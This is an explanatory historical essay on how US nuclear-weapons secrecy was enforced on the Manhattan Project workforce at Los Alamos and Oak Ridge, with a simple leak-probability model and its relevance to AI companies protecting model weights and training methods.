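# How nuclear weapons secrecy was enforced on its workforce, and which parts could transfer to AI

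## How many people worked on the bomb, and how many knew

Nuclear weapons secrecy is the rules, laws and institutions that governments use to try to stop knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons from spreading. In the United States it took shape during the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Soviet system relied on closed cities, which people could enter, live in or leave only with official permission. Both governments had to keep secrets that were held partly in workers' memories, and those workers included builders, typists and machine operators as well as physicists.

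Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have a related problem. They want to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also want to protect unpublished training methods, called algorithmic secrets, which an employee can carry out of the building in memory. The Manhattan Project is an obvious precedent, but it was much larger than the small group of government scientists in the desert that people often picture. It made about 610,000 hires, mostly through private contractors, and few of those workers knew what the work was for.

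Classification is the official decision that a piece of information is secret and how secret it is. By November 1945 the Manhattan Project used four grades (Top Secret, Secret, Confidential and Restricted). Restricted, the lowest, covered even fairly trivial administrative matters. A security clearance is an official finding, after an investigation, that a person may receive secret information. Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a clearance may receive secret information only if their task requires it. Compartmentalization means dividing a project's information so that each worker receives only the part their job requires.

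### Physicists censor themselves

Secrecy about the bomb began voluntarily, among physicists. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom, and within months many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, began asking colleagues to hold back their results on fission. Most of the American and British physicists were receptive, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his history of US classification. But Szilard's group had trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, some Americans saw no need for the restriction, and the 1939 attempt failed.

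Self-censorship worked better the following year. Szilard withheld a paper in February 1940, and others did the same. When the scientists took the question to the government's uranium committee that April, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that they impose whatever censorship they felt necessary; the government would do nothing. In June Gregory Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, put a review procedure into effect. His committee read papers on fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Journals would eventually print these papers under their original dates, so physicists, who publish partly to establish who found something first, would still get the credit.

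One withheld paper reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and the American measurement indicated that graphite (a form of carbon) would work very well. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong. They turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. Quist thinks the German effort might have looked significantly different if they had seen the American result.

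That seems right for the German reactor but doubtful for a German bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *The Manhattan Project* that German Army Ordnance judged a weapon technically feasible in early 1942. It declined to mount a major effort because of the expense, risk and time required, and because German leaders expected to win the war soon anyway. Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine that Germany would have had a bomb in time for the war even if the reactor had worked. Keeping the graphite results secret was therefore a success for self-censorship, but probably a smaller one than is usually claimed.

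Breit's scheme cost the state almost nothing, and it suited a field small enough that one committee could read its papers. It also drew on fear of Nazi Germany, which the refugees among the physicists felt directly. None of this would obviously carry over to an industrial project with tens of thousands of workers.

### Where compartmentalization came from

The scientists' own administrators adopted compartmentalization before the Army did. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a civilian body meant to bring scientists into weapons research. Its chairman was Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution, and its members included the presidents of Harvard and MIT.

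Many officers doubted that the NDRC's academics, who were used to telling everyone about their work, could keep quiet. So the NDRC's members took an oath of allegiance and required their staff to take one too. They made chief investigators sign secrecy pledges, obtained Army or Navy clearances for key employees, and adopted the rule that nobody would receive more classified information than his task required. The NDRC's secretary later concluded that such rigid compartmentalization had been unnecessary, though he thought it had probably made the armed services more willing to share their secrets early on. His account suggests that the NDRC adopted the practice at least partly to reassure the services.

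The Army took over the bomb project in June 1942 and formed the Manhattan Engineer District to run it. General Leslie Groves, who soon commanded the whole effort, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The District set two rules for access to classified information:

- a person must need the information to carry out the job;
- the person may have only as much of it as the job requires.

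The first rule determines whether someone gets access, and the second determines how much. The District also told managers to organise employees into small teams as far as possible, and barred each team from inspecting or discussing the others' work.

Bush's committee had applied the principle mainly to research. The US National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the Army extended it to nearly everything. Officials broke up plant blueprints before distributing them, so that no recipient could see the overall design. They specified that suppliers should make and assemble each piece of equipment in different places. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms, which made it harder for any one firm to guess their use.

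When two sites had to cooperate, their leaders negotiated what information could pass between them. In June 1943 Groves met the heads of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on reactors, and of Los Alamos in New Mexico, which designed the bomb. They agreed to exchange only data that would benefit work at both places. The agreement listed the permitted and forbidden topics and named the people who could exchange information. The most sensitive matters could be shared only through a personal visit to Chicago by the director of Los Alamos or a designated group leader.

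Groves applied the secrecy rules regardless of rank, including to members of Congress and the military, and for a long time hardly any legislators knew what they were funding. In 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, War Department leaders briefed three leaders of the House and four senators. Those seven then helped keep the secret from the rest of Congress.

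Szilard and Groves disagreed about whether these rules slowed the bomb. Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if the people who held the two halves of an important insight had not been in different compartments. Groves believed the rules made the work more efficient by keeping scientists focused on their own problems. Neither man was neutral, and nobody can test how the project would have gone without the rules. Quist accepts that the policy caused a significant delay in at least one instance, which makes Groves's claim of a pure gain in efficiency hard to defend. Szilard's eighteen months is a much larger claim, and it rests mainly on his word.

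### Employed, cleared and informed

How many people did these rules cover? There are really three counts here, and they differ enormously.

The largest figure is the number of people employed. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses a once-secret official report on personnel to give a peak of 125,310 active employees in mid-1944. People constantly left and were replaced, so the cumulative figure is far higher, at about 610,000 hires up to the end of 1946. Wellerstein read that total off a bar chart, so it is approximate. It also counts hires, so somebody who quit one site and joined another may appear twice. The figure of "well over 600,000 people" in the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* is probably safer to read as hires too. For the period that matters most, up to August 1945, Wellerstein estimates about 485,000,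 or roughly one American in 250.

These figures are for contractors' employees. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide each ran one of the main uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The government paid for the work, but most workers had a private employer. Los Alamos, the site most people picture, is barely visible on Wellerstein's employment chart, and had a little over 2,500 people at the end of the war.

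The number of people cleared is harder to establish, because the personnel totals do not list it separately. It would also greatly overstate how many people could have given the secret away. According to the Nuclear Museum, every employee at a project site wore a badge showing a clearance level, which usually depended on the person's job. Construction workers and junior engineers typically had a low level, which let them do their work without learning much about its purpose. Leading scientists had white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb.

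The best-known figures for how many people knew come from a 1945 *Life* magazine article, quoted in PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* The magazine guessed that perhaps a thousand people knew the work involved atoms, and that no more than a few dozen knew the project's "full meaning". The second figure looks much too low if "full meaning" just means that the project was building an atomic bomb, given how many scientists had white badges. It is more believable if the phrase means an overview of the sites, the schedule and the plans for use. Either way, the informed group was a tiny share of the half a million workers, most likely no more than a few thousand people.

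### A simple model of leaks

Why should the size of that group matter so much? Suppose that each person who knows a secret leaks it with probability *p* in any given year. One person then stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*. If *N* people have to stay quiet for *t* years, there are *N* × *t* such person-years, and all of them must pass without a leak:

chance of no leak = (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*)

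If *p* is 0.1%, one person in a thousand leaks each year. The chance of keeping a secret for three years is then about 74% with 100 people, and about 3 in 10 million with 5,000 equally trustworthy people.

The 0.1% is only an illustration. The nearest thing to a measurement is in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), a paper on whether conspiracies such as a faked moon landing could have stayed hidden. Grimes used three real secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and a scandal over FBI forensic science. For each, he estimated how many people could have known and how long the secret lasted, and assumed that the chance of exposure within that time was at least even. His values of *p* run from about 0.0004% to 0.0245% a year, so 0.1% is about four times his highest. The table applies the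 formula above to all three rates, again for three years.

| People who know | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.0245% (Grimes, highest) | *p* = 0.0004% (Grimes, lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 3 in 10 million | 2.5% | 94% |
| 125,000 | effectively zero | effectively zero | 22% |

In the middle row, 5,000 people will either almost certainly keep a secret for three years or almost certainly fail to, depending on which of Grimes's estimates is closer to the truth. His estimates also have opposing biases. He used generous headcounts (for PRISM, the agency's entire staff of 30,000), which lowers *p*, but he could study only secrets that came out, which raises it.

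Grimes's formula also wrongly uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the expected number of leaks that year. Because a chance can't exceed one, the formula gives any number of people at least about a 5% chance of keeping the secret for three years. The table therefore uses only his values of *p*.

The simple model treats leaks as independent, but Soviet intelligence recruited at the Berkeley laboratory through Communist Party contacts, and one recruit could lead to others. The model also assumes that everyone knows the same amount, which compartmentalization is meant to prevent.

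Its worst assumption is that all leaks matter equally. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that the project's official history records over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people. Spread over the peak workforce for three years, that comes to about 0.4% per person per year, well above even the illustrative rate. Yet most cases seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators looked into several Southern clergymen who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless Bible college pamphlet. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, did more damage by giving the Soviet Union a substantial part of the bomb's technical design. The project's counterintelligence officers learned of the Los Alamos spying only after the war.

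Even so, the model helps distinguish what each secrecy measure does. Compartmentalization keeps *N* down and limits what any single leaker can give away. Clearances, criminal penalties and control over where people live are mostly attempts to lower *p*. Appeals to patriotism, which the official history says the wartime project chiefly relied on, serve the same purpose. Such measures would have to cut *p* by a factor of fifty to make a secret as safe with 5,000 informed people as with 100.

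The first question to ask of every case is therefore whether the instrument worked only because few people knew the secret. The second is whether it needed the state to pay for the work, either by employing the workers directly or by paying the bills while a private firm employed them, as DuPont did at Hanford.

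## Los Alamos: open discussion inside a fence

Most Manhattan Project sites told each worker only what the job required. Los Alamos, the bomb-design laboratory, let its scientists discuss almost the whole problem with one another. In exchange, they accepted guards, opened mail and tight limits on where they could go. Despite these controls, at least four people there spied for the Soviet Union.

### The bargain

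Before the laboratory existed, physicists were studying bomb design under contracts spread across nine institutions, from Cornell to Stanford. *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) records that this dispersal seriously hampered even basic measurements. Wellerstein notes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that the project's leaders also feared secrets would leak from universities. In November 1942 Groves chose a boys' school on an isolated mesa as the new site.

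J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from the University of California, became the director of Los Alamos. Many of the scientists he hoped to recruit had experienced compartmentalization in other war research and strongly opposed it. They argued that physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to work together to solve problems that nobody could yet foresee, and to do so before the uranium and plutonium arrived. A need-to-know rule requires someone to decide in advance what information each person needs, which is hard when nobody can predict the next problem.

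The compromise gave staff freedom inside the laboratory in exchange for harsher restrictions around it. Isolation kept outsiders away and separated the staff from friends and colleagues through whom secrets might have spread.

This account comes from David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume of the official history and was close to Oppenheimer's side. Hawkins was a philosopher whom Oppenheimer had recruited as an administrative aide, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves's own correspondence still supports the outline of the account.

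Groves originally wanted a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, opposition from Oppenheimer's recruits forced him to back down, though he reserved the right to try again. In the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943), Groves and his scientific adviser, Harvard president James Conant, put off any commissions until at least January 1944 and promised that no civilian already working there would have to accept one, and the change to a military laboratory never happened.

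Their letter also made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among his civilian staff and their families. Hawkins and colleagues treat this as a guarantee that the Army would not control what scientists told each other. This arrangement also gave the scientists a reason to police themselves. Night patrols picked up about thirty unsecured documents a week, and laboratory officials worried that such lapses would give the military an excuse to take over.

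### Who could know what

A coloured badge showed how much each person could learn. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Faces of Project Y*, gives the scheme:

- **Yellow:** the holder could enter technical areas but receive no classified information. Guards had these.
- **Blue:** the holder could receive classified information, but nothing technical. Clerks and warehouse staff had these.
- **Red:** the holder could receive some technical information within a narrow compartment. Technicians and secretaries had these.
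- **White:** the holder could know everything that Los Alamos was doing.

So the laboratory's compartments separated the scientists from everyone else but not from one another. In *Secrets*, a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, Bernstein describes white-badge access as still subject to need to know. That restriction probably made little difference in practice, because Oppenheimer defined need so broadly. Under his rules of June 1943, people could see a document if it would help them work more effectively, or even if it would help them keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could grant access to particular items, and division leaders could recommend a cleared person for general access. The rules didn't restrict conversation, beyond urging people to think before they spoke.

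Groves worried most about the colloquium, a weekly talk for the scientific staff. It began in May 1943 at the suggestion of Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists. Anyone who attended regularly would get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Hawkins and colleagues concede that it was the hardest channel to justify on narrow technical grounds, since reports and smaller meetings already carried most of the information. Its main value was the sense of common effort it gave people.

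Groves objected that the talks were a major security hazard. Oppenheimer answered that they raised morale. Robert Seidel writes in *Here's your damned organization chart* that Oppenheimer also argued that people who understood the work would better understand the need to keep quiet about it. Groves believed that people can't give away what they don't know, while Oppenheimer was betting that knowing more would make them more careful. In terms of the leak model, Oppenheimer accepted a larger *N* in the hope of a lower *p*.

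Under the compromise, only "staff members" (people with scientific degrees or equivalent training) could attend the talks, and Groves banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering at the other sites. Speakers also tended to skip matters of little scientific interest but high military value, and sometimes left out the numbers.

### Life behind the fence

The Army made the whole area a military reservation. One fence enclosed the town and another the Technical Area, where the laboratories stood. Staff needed a security clearance before starting work, and an intelligence officer then lectured each of them on the penalties for talking.

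Many of the restrictions applied outside working hours and to families. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History, Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* (1973) describes most of them. At first employees could not receive visitors, though the Army later allowed social visits from friends and relatives. Their families could not live in any other town within 40 miles. Residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies until autumn 1944, when the Army began to allow trips nearby, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque. Scientists needed Oppenheimer's authority and clearance from the security office for work trips. The Nuclear Museum adds that nobody could travel between project sites without Groves's permission.

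The state government had to help hide who lived at Los Alamos. It issued driving licences and accepted tax forms under numbers instead of names. The Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Guarding science* mentions that even birth certificates gave the address as P.O. Box 1663, which served the whole town. Residents paid state income tax but could not vote in New Mexico in the 1944 presidential election, because they lived on a federal reservation.

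After a few letters arrived opened, apparently by mistake, residents began to suspect that the Army was reading their mail. Groves ordered an investigation, which found no censorship. But the episode led officials to decide that censorship would be a useful precaution, and Oppenheimer approved it. From December 1943, censors read all incoming and outgoing personal mail, and told everyone they were doing so. Security staff also reviewed telegrams and listened to some long-distance telephone calls.

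Army intelligence agents watched the surrounding towns, and armed guards traveled with the most important scientists. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, visited under the name "Nicholas Baker". The agents following him reported that he and his son were so absent-minded that one agent had to stop them from walking into traffic.

The physical barriers were unreliable. The alarm on the Technical Area fence went off in strong winds, and the guards stopped using it after January 1945. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the outer fence had holes big enough to walk through. He amused himself by repeatedly leaving through the gate and coming back through a hole, until the sergeant noticed that he kept going out without coming in.

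These measures depended only partly on the government paying the workforce. The University of California employed the civilian scientists under a War Department contract, but the censorship rested on a wartime Army regulation covering people and areas under military jurisdiction, and the guards were soldiers on a military reservation. A private employer could copy the badges and the colloquium without much trouble, but would find it much harder to fence in a town or obtain the right to open residents' letters.

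### What the restrictions cost

The bargain covered only discussion within Los Alamos. Groves kept strict compartments between Los Alamos and the rest of the project, and Oppenheimer's deputy, Edward Condon, resigned over this on 26 April 1943, within weeks of the laboratory's opening. Oppenheimer never managed to replace Condon, a physicist who had directed research at the electrical company Westinghouse. Condon told him that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". He was mainly concerned that the laboratory could not keep in proper contact with the sites it relied on.

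Condon was at least partly right. The June 1943 agreement with the Chicago laboratory covered chemical and metallurgical data and some nuclear measurements, but not the design of weapons or the design and operation of the plutonium reactors. Only three people at Los Alamos could receive estimates of when large amounts of uranium and plutonium would arrive.

Los Alamos needed those dates because the bomb had to be ready when the material was. But the estimates it received that summer were vague and contradicted each other. The laboratory's Governing Board, made up of Oppenheimer and his senior staff, concluded that it could not schedule the work and that unnecessary delays would certainly follow. It pressed for a full-time representative at Oak Ridge. In November 1943 Groves's organisation agreed to let Oppenheimer visit the plants there, but the problem eased only when material began to arrive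 the following spring.

Secrecy also caused smaller problems. The University of California bought the laboratory's supplies through an office in Los Angeles, which then shipped them on, so that no one could work out the laboratory's purpose from its orders. A committee that reviewed the laboratory for Groves in spring 1943 heard that this office had caused serious and avoidable delays. Most of the officers who ran the town did not know what the laboratory was for, which made cooperation harder. When staff needed information from military agencies that could not know Los Alamos existed, they used false addresses, a Denver telephone number and identity cards from another organisation.

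Compartments limited what a spy at Los Alamos could learn about how the production plants worked, though nobody has measured this benefit. Groves's side also claimed that compartments kept scientists focused, which is not very convincing here. The scientists wanted delivery dates because their own schedule depended on them, so withholding the dates can hardly have kept them on task.

The Governing Board never quantified the delay, so this case can't confirm Szilard's claim that compartmentalization caused an eighteen-month delay. It does show that a rule can withhold information from people whose jobs require it. Under the Army's own need-to-know principle, they should have received the schedules.

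### Four spies

Neither the fence nor the vetting stopped four known Soviet spies.

| Spy | Route into Los Alamos | What vetting missed or discounted | What he passed on | When identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist with the British Mission, arrived August 1944 | Communist Party membership in Germany; spying since 1941 | Detailed information on weapon design | 1949, from decoded Soviet cables; confessed January 1950 |
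| Theodore Hall | Physicist recruited from Harvard at 18, arrived January 1944 | Left-wing sympathies; he had not yet contacted the Soviets | Design information that supplemented and confirmed Fuchs's | 1950, from decoded cables; public only in the mid-1990s |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist, arrived August 1944 | Membership of the Young Communist League; a brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who was a Soviet agent | Rough sketches and notes from the workshops | June 1950, after a courier confessed |
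| Oscar Seborer | Army engineer, arrived late 1944 | Family ties to the Communist Party | Mostly unknown | Mid-1950s, by the FBI; public only in 2019 |

At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer called Fuchs by far the gravest of the known leaks (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Fuchs was a young Communist who had fought Nazi Brownshirts in the streets before he fled Germany. The British security service had a report of his politics from the German authorities but gave it little weight. The weak point was his clearance, because the Americans relied on Britain's assurance and did not investigate him themselves.

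Hall is a harder case for any vetting system because no check on his past could have found spying that he had not yet started. He offered his help to the Soviet Union in October 1944, while on leave in New York, about nine months after he arrived at Los Alamos. The government never charged him because the main evidence against him was in decoded cables that it wanted to keep secret.

Stricter political vetting might well have excluded Fuchs and Greenglass, but it would also have excluded many people who did no harm. David Hawkins, who had been a Communist Party member until 1940, worked closely with Oppenheimer and wrote the laboratory's secret history, and he isn't among the known spies. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the leading fission physicists, because he had signed some petitions. Vannevar Bush overrode the refusal. He thought it could be safer to bring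 a doubtful scientist into the project, under oath and observation, than to leave him outside and free to talk. That reasoning is sensible if the danger is gossip, but it offers little defence against someone willing to lie under oath.

The spies mostly got around the isolation by waiting for a trip off the site. Harry Gold, a chemist who worked as a Soviet courier, met Fuchs in Santa Fe in June 1945 and Greenglass in Albuquerque the next day. The published travel rules had put both towns off limits, so either the Army had relaxed the rules by then or it wasn't enforcing them very well. No isolation short of imprisonment could have stopped the spies, because a spy needs only a few meetings.

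The case for blaming the colloquium for the espionage is weaker than it looks. Fuchs worked in the Theoretical Division, and his own calculations concerned the design of the bomb. Strict compartments would have limited what he knew about other people's work, but he would still have known his own. Open discussion probably made his reports more complete, and it may have mattered more for Hall, who was more junior.

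The Greenglass case is some evidence that compartments limit damage. Greenglass was a machinist outside the circle of scientists, and the information he supplied was much cruder than Fuchs's. He also had far less training in physics, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from his restricted access.

### How often people spied

The four cases give a rough check on the leak model, which used an illustrative 0.1% chance per year that any one person leaks. Suppose the laboratory's staff grew steadily from almost nothing in April 1943 to 2,500 in August 1945, about 2.3 years later. The average would be 1,250 people, and the total about 3,000 person-years:

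4 spies ÷ 3,000 person-years ≈ 0.13% per person per year

This is close to the illustrative figure. It's about five times the highest rate Grimes found in his three exposed conspiracies, and more than 300 times his lowest.

This rate is uncertain because it is based on only four spies. Even if the 3,000 is right, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.34%. The rate also depends on who is counted. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory estimates that the town had 5,675 people at the end of 1944 and 8,200 in 1945. Counting everyone, including children and construction workers, would give roughly 11,000 person-years and a rate of about 0.04%. The true rate could be higher, because some spies may never have been discovered. Seborer's name became public only when the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified him, more than seventy years after he arrived.

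Even the low estimates are above Grimes's highest rate. One likely reason is that he studied secrets that insiders exposed to the public. Spies can hope to avoid the publicity and punishment that whistleblowers usually have to accept. A foreign government also badly wanted the information at Los Alamos and already had couriers and sympathisers in the country. For secrets of that kind, 0.1% a year seems a more reasonable guess than Grimes's figures.

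### How much the spies sped up the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. The device closely followed the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists had ideas for a lighter, more powerful design, which they tested in 1951, but their leaders wanted to begin with one they knew would work.

Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet programme do not vary widely. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put it at eighteen months or more, counting spies at other sites as well as Los Alamos. David Holloway's history of the programme, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), gives about one to two years.

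There is a good argument for a lower figure. A bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, and the Soviet Union was short of uranium ore for years. Its first plutonium production reactor started up only in June 1948, fourteen months before the test. If Soviet physicists could have finished their own design in the time it took to produce the plutonium, the stolen design saved little time. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the programme, also distrusted the intelligence and had scientists repeat much of the work, often without telling them where the ideas had come from.

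But the intelligence could have helped in ways that the reactor's start date doesn't reflect. Soviet leaders learned from it early on that the project was worth a huge investment, and physicists used it to avoid dead ends. Fuchs and Hall also supplied information on the method that made the plutonium bomb work, which the Soviets couldn't get from official publications. Bernstein points out that the Smyth Report, the technical history of the US project that the government released in August 1945, discussed plutonium production at length but left out that method.

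It therefore seems reasonable to estimate that espionage as a whole saved the Soviet Union one to two years, with the contribution from Los Alamos probably towards the lower end. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have built a bomb without the spies, because it had capable physicists who knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible.

### Secrecy in a group that has to share ideas

The benefit of open discussion inside Los Alamos is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the project with compartments there. The best evidence is probably what outsiders contributed. Most of the laboratory's physicists had little experience with the motion of fluids, which they needed to understand explosions. Hawkins and colleagues credit much of the physical understanding to discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British specialist. Bohr noticed that the staff had neglected basic questions about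 fission while they dealt with urgent production problems, and his interest prompted new experiments. Both men contributed because they could look at problems that no need-to-know rule would have assigned to them in advance.

Taylor and Bohr came to Los Alamos through the same British connection that brought Fuchs. It was unclear at first whether members of the British Mission would work as a separate group or join existing ones. They joined existing groups and eventually worked in nearly every division, which made them more useful but also gave a spy access to more of the laboratory.

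Hawkins and colleagues report that, for the scientific staff, interest in the work and a sense of its importance largely made up for the restrictions. Technical and administrative workers, who lived under many of the same restrictions but had less access to the ideas, were much harder to recruit. The war also helped with recruitment, and a peacetime laboratory would presumably have to pay people more to accept the same isolation.

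The other difficulty was size, since the original plan was for only about a hundred scientists. At the rate of spying estimated above, a group of a hundred would have had roughly a 73% chance of getting through the same 2.3 years without a spy. For Los Alamos's actual staff, the chance was about 2%. This comparison slightly overstates the small group's advantage, because it treats every employee as equally likely to spy and doesn't account for how much each one knew. But a research group that tells all its members everything takes on more risk with each person it hires, and Los Alamos kept hiring because a hundred scientists could not have turned the physics into a weapon.

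## Oak Ridge: mass employment without knowledge of the purpose

At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Army and its contractors hired tens of thousands of people and told most of them nothing about what they were making. Many quit within months. The managers of Los Alamos, by contrast, told their scientists almost everything and tried to keep them behind a fence.

The workers were making enriched uranium. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and a bomb needs the slightly lighter uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of it. Oak Ridge had two main separation plants, Y-12 (using magnets) and K-25 (using gaseous diffusion), and an experimental reactor called X-10.

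Peak employment at Oak Ridge is hard to determine because the Manhattan District's personnel history combines the project's sites. Across all sites, construction employment peaked at about 90,000 in April 1944, and employment in operations and research peaked at 68,928 in May 1945. Oak Ridge probably accounted for most of the second figure, since Wellerstein's chart shows that its plants needed far more operators than Hanford's. The Marginalian's 2013 review of Denise Kiernan's book *The Girls of Atomic City* gives a figure of 70,000 workers in the town, without separating builders from plant staff.

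### One job at Y-12

Y-12 separated uranium in machines called calutrons. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a curve. The lighter atoms curve more tightly, so the two kinds land in different collectors. At the same charge and voltage, the radius of the curve depends on the square root of the mass:

radius for uranium-235 ÷ radius for uranium-238 = √(235 ÷ 238) ≈ 0.994

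The paths differ by only about 0.6%, so somebody had to keep the electrical settings steady or the beam would miss its collector. At Berkeley, where physicists developed the machine, every operator had a doctorate in physics or a master's degree in engineering. The firm that ran Y-12 couldn't find enough people with those degrees, so it began hiring young women straight out of high school. Robert Livingston, who moved from Berkeley to Y-12, called this "more or less an act of faith", according to Y-12's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*.

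Ruth Huddleston, one of the operators, told the Department of Energy that she had been working in a hosiery mill when the other girls began talking about applying for jobs at Oak Ridge. Dorothy Wilkinson, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, had a stronger reason to go. She had lost a brother on the battleship *Arizona* at Pearl Harbor and wanted to do something for the war.

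Huddleston trained for a week, according to Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*, though the Wikipedia article *Calutron Girls* gives three weeks for operators in general. Her employer told her not to discuss the work with family or friends. All she needed to know was that she was helping to end the war.

Gladys Owens, who worked at Y-12 in 1945, remembered a man in authority coming to her class on the last day. He told the class he could explain how to do the job but not what the job was, and added that "if our enemy gets it first, God help us!" Owens reportedly remembered this word for word sixty years later, but the tourism site Explore Oak Ridge gives a different version of her account, so the exact words are doubtful.

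Huddleston worked eight-hour shifts at a "cubicle", a control panel covered in meters and knobs, with the calutrons in the next room. She turned the knobs to keep a needle in the right place. If something went wrong, operators called a supervisor. Explore Oak Ridge claims that the operators did better than the scientists, who wasted time looking for the cause of a fault and adjusted the dials too much. That may be a little flattering, but Livingston agreed that the operators needed very little supervision, and the plant eventually had some of them running as many as four cubicles at once.

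The meters that calutron operators watched would have shown different readings as the plant fed in more highly enriched uranium. Engineers therefore fitted them with shunts, which divert part of the current, to keep the needle's correct position the same. George Banic, who worked on the calutrons for years, said that the operators did not know the material's purity and did not need to. An operator could watch the panel for months without learning how well the plant was doing, so she could have told a spy little beyond where to keep the needle.

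Technical staff knew more but couldn't say so. Bill Wilcox, a chemist, asked at his job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret. He worked with uranium at Y-12 and, under threat of imprisonment, had to call it by the code name "Tuballoy", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*.

### Guards, posters and missing colleagues

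Workers wore the project's usual coded badges and worked behind barbed wire and checkpoints. The National Counterintelligence Center describes civilian guards and military police on the reservation, a security office in each of the three process areas, and a board that reviewed security cases. A billboard showed the three wise monkeys with a message to workers to leave behind whatever they had seen, done or heard at the site.

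The evidence on informants is weaker. The Marginalian mentions spies in the town, and the Army certainly ran undercover investigations, but neither shows how many ordinary workers reported on one another. The security division drew 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the Army's counterintelligence pool for the whole project. It also hired many civilians, but it can't have listened to more than a small share of the conversations among 125,000 people.

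District representatives openly monitored unions at Oak Ridge by attending their meetings and, with the unions' permission, reading some of their correspondence. The government also postponed union elections in the plants because public hearings might have revealed secret information. The District opened the site to the unions in spring 1946. Ordinary labour disputes still occurred throughout this period. Construction workers at Oak Ridge stopped work 32 times up to the end of 1946, losing 0.15% of their potential working time.

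People lost their jobs for talking. *A Secrecy Sieve*, in the Los Alamos Daily Post, reports that a young secretary at Oak Ridge wrote to her uncle that the war would end soon, once "the product" was finished. Her employer dismissed her after she left the letter on a bus and somebody found it. The Tennessee Encyclopedia mentions testimony that operators who talked "disappeared" quickly and that their colleagues never saw them again.

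These stories probably overstate the number of dismissals for talking. People left the operating plants at an average rate of 6.6% a month, so a room of thirty operators would lose about two every month for various reasons. Nobody had to explain why someone had left, and the other operators could easily assume it was for talking. For construction workers, the main recorded grounds for dismissal were poor work and chronic absence. Still, a rumour that people vanished for talking would have deterred others whether or not it was true.

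### The workers who left

Construction turnover was even higher, averaging 17% a month. At constant rates, a construction worker would stay about six months on average (1 ÷ 0.17) and a plant worker about fifteen (1 ÷ 0.066). Wellerstein's averages include the postwar period, when construction turnover reached about 42% in one month, so wartime stays were probably longer.

Suppose a plant keeps a steady number of jobs, *J*, and replaces a fraction *r* of its workers each month. After *t* months, the number of people who have worked there is:

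*J* × (1 + *rt*)

For 1,000 operating jobs, the formula gives about 1,800 people employed over a year, 800 of whom have left, and for 1,000 construction jobs it gives about 3,000, of whom 2,000 have left. The formula double-counts anyone who left and came back, but former construction workers would still soon outnumber current ones.

Workers who left still remembered what they had learned on the job. The Army kept some control over soldiers after they left, and the District kept track of those it had transferred out so that nobody would send them to Europe or anywhere else the enemy might capture them. Most workers were civilians, who could go home or look for another job. Anyone who quit while the project still needed them could be refused a certificate of availability, and the refusal technically barred them from other work for sixty days. This discouraged people from leaving but didn't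 stop them from talking afterwards.

Departing workers knew very little, which was the secret's main protection. A former operator who knew only how to hold a meter's needle steady barely added to *N* in the leak model. The Army could therefore tolerate turnover at Oak Ridge that would have been alarming among the scientists at Los Alamos.

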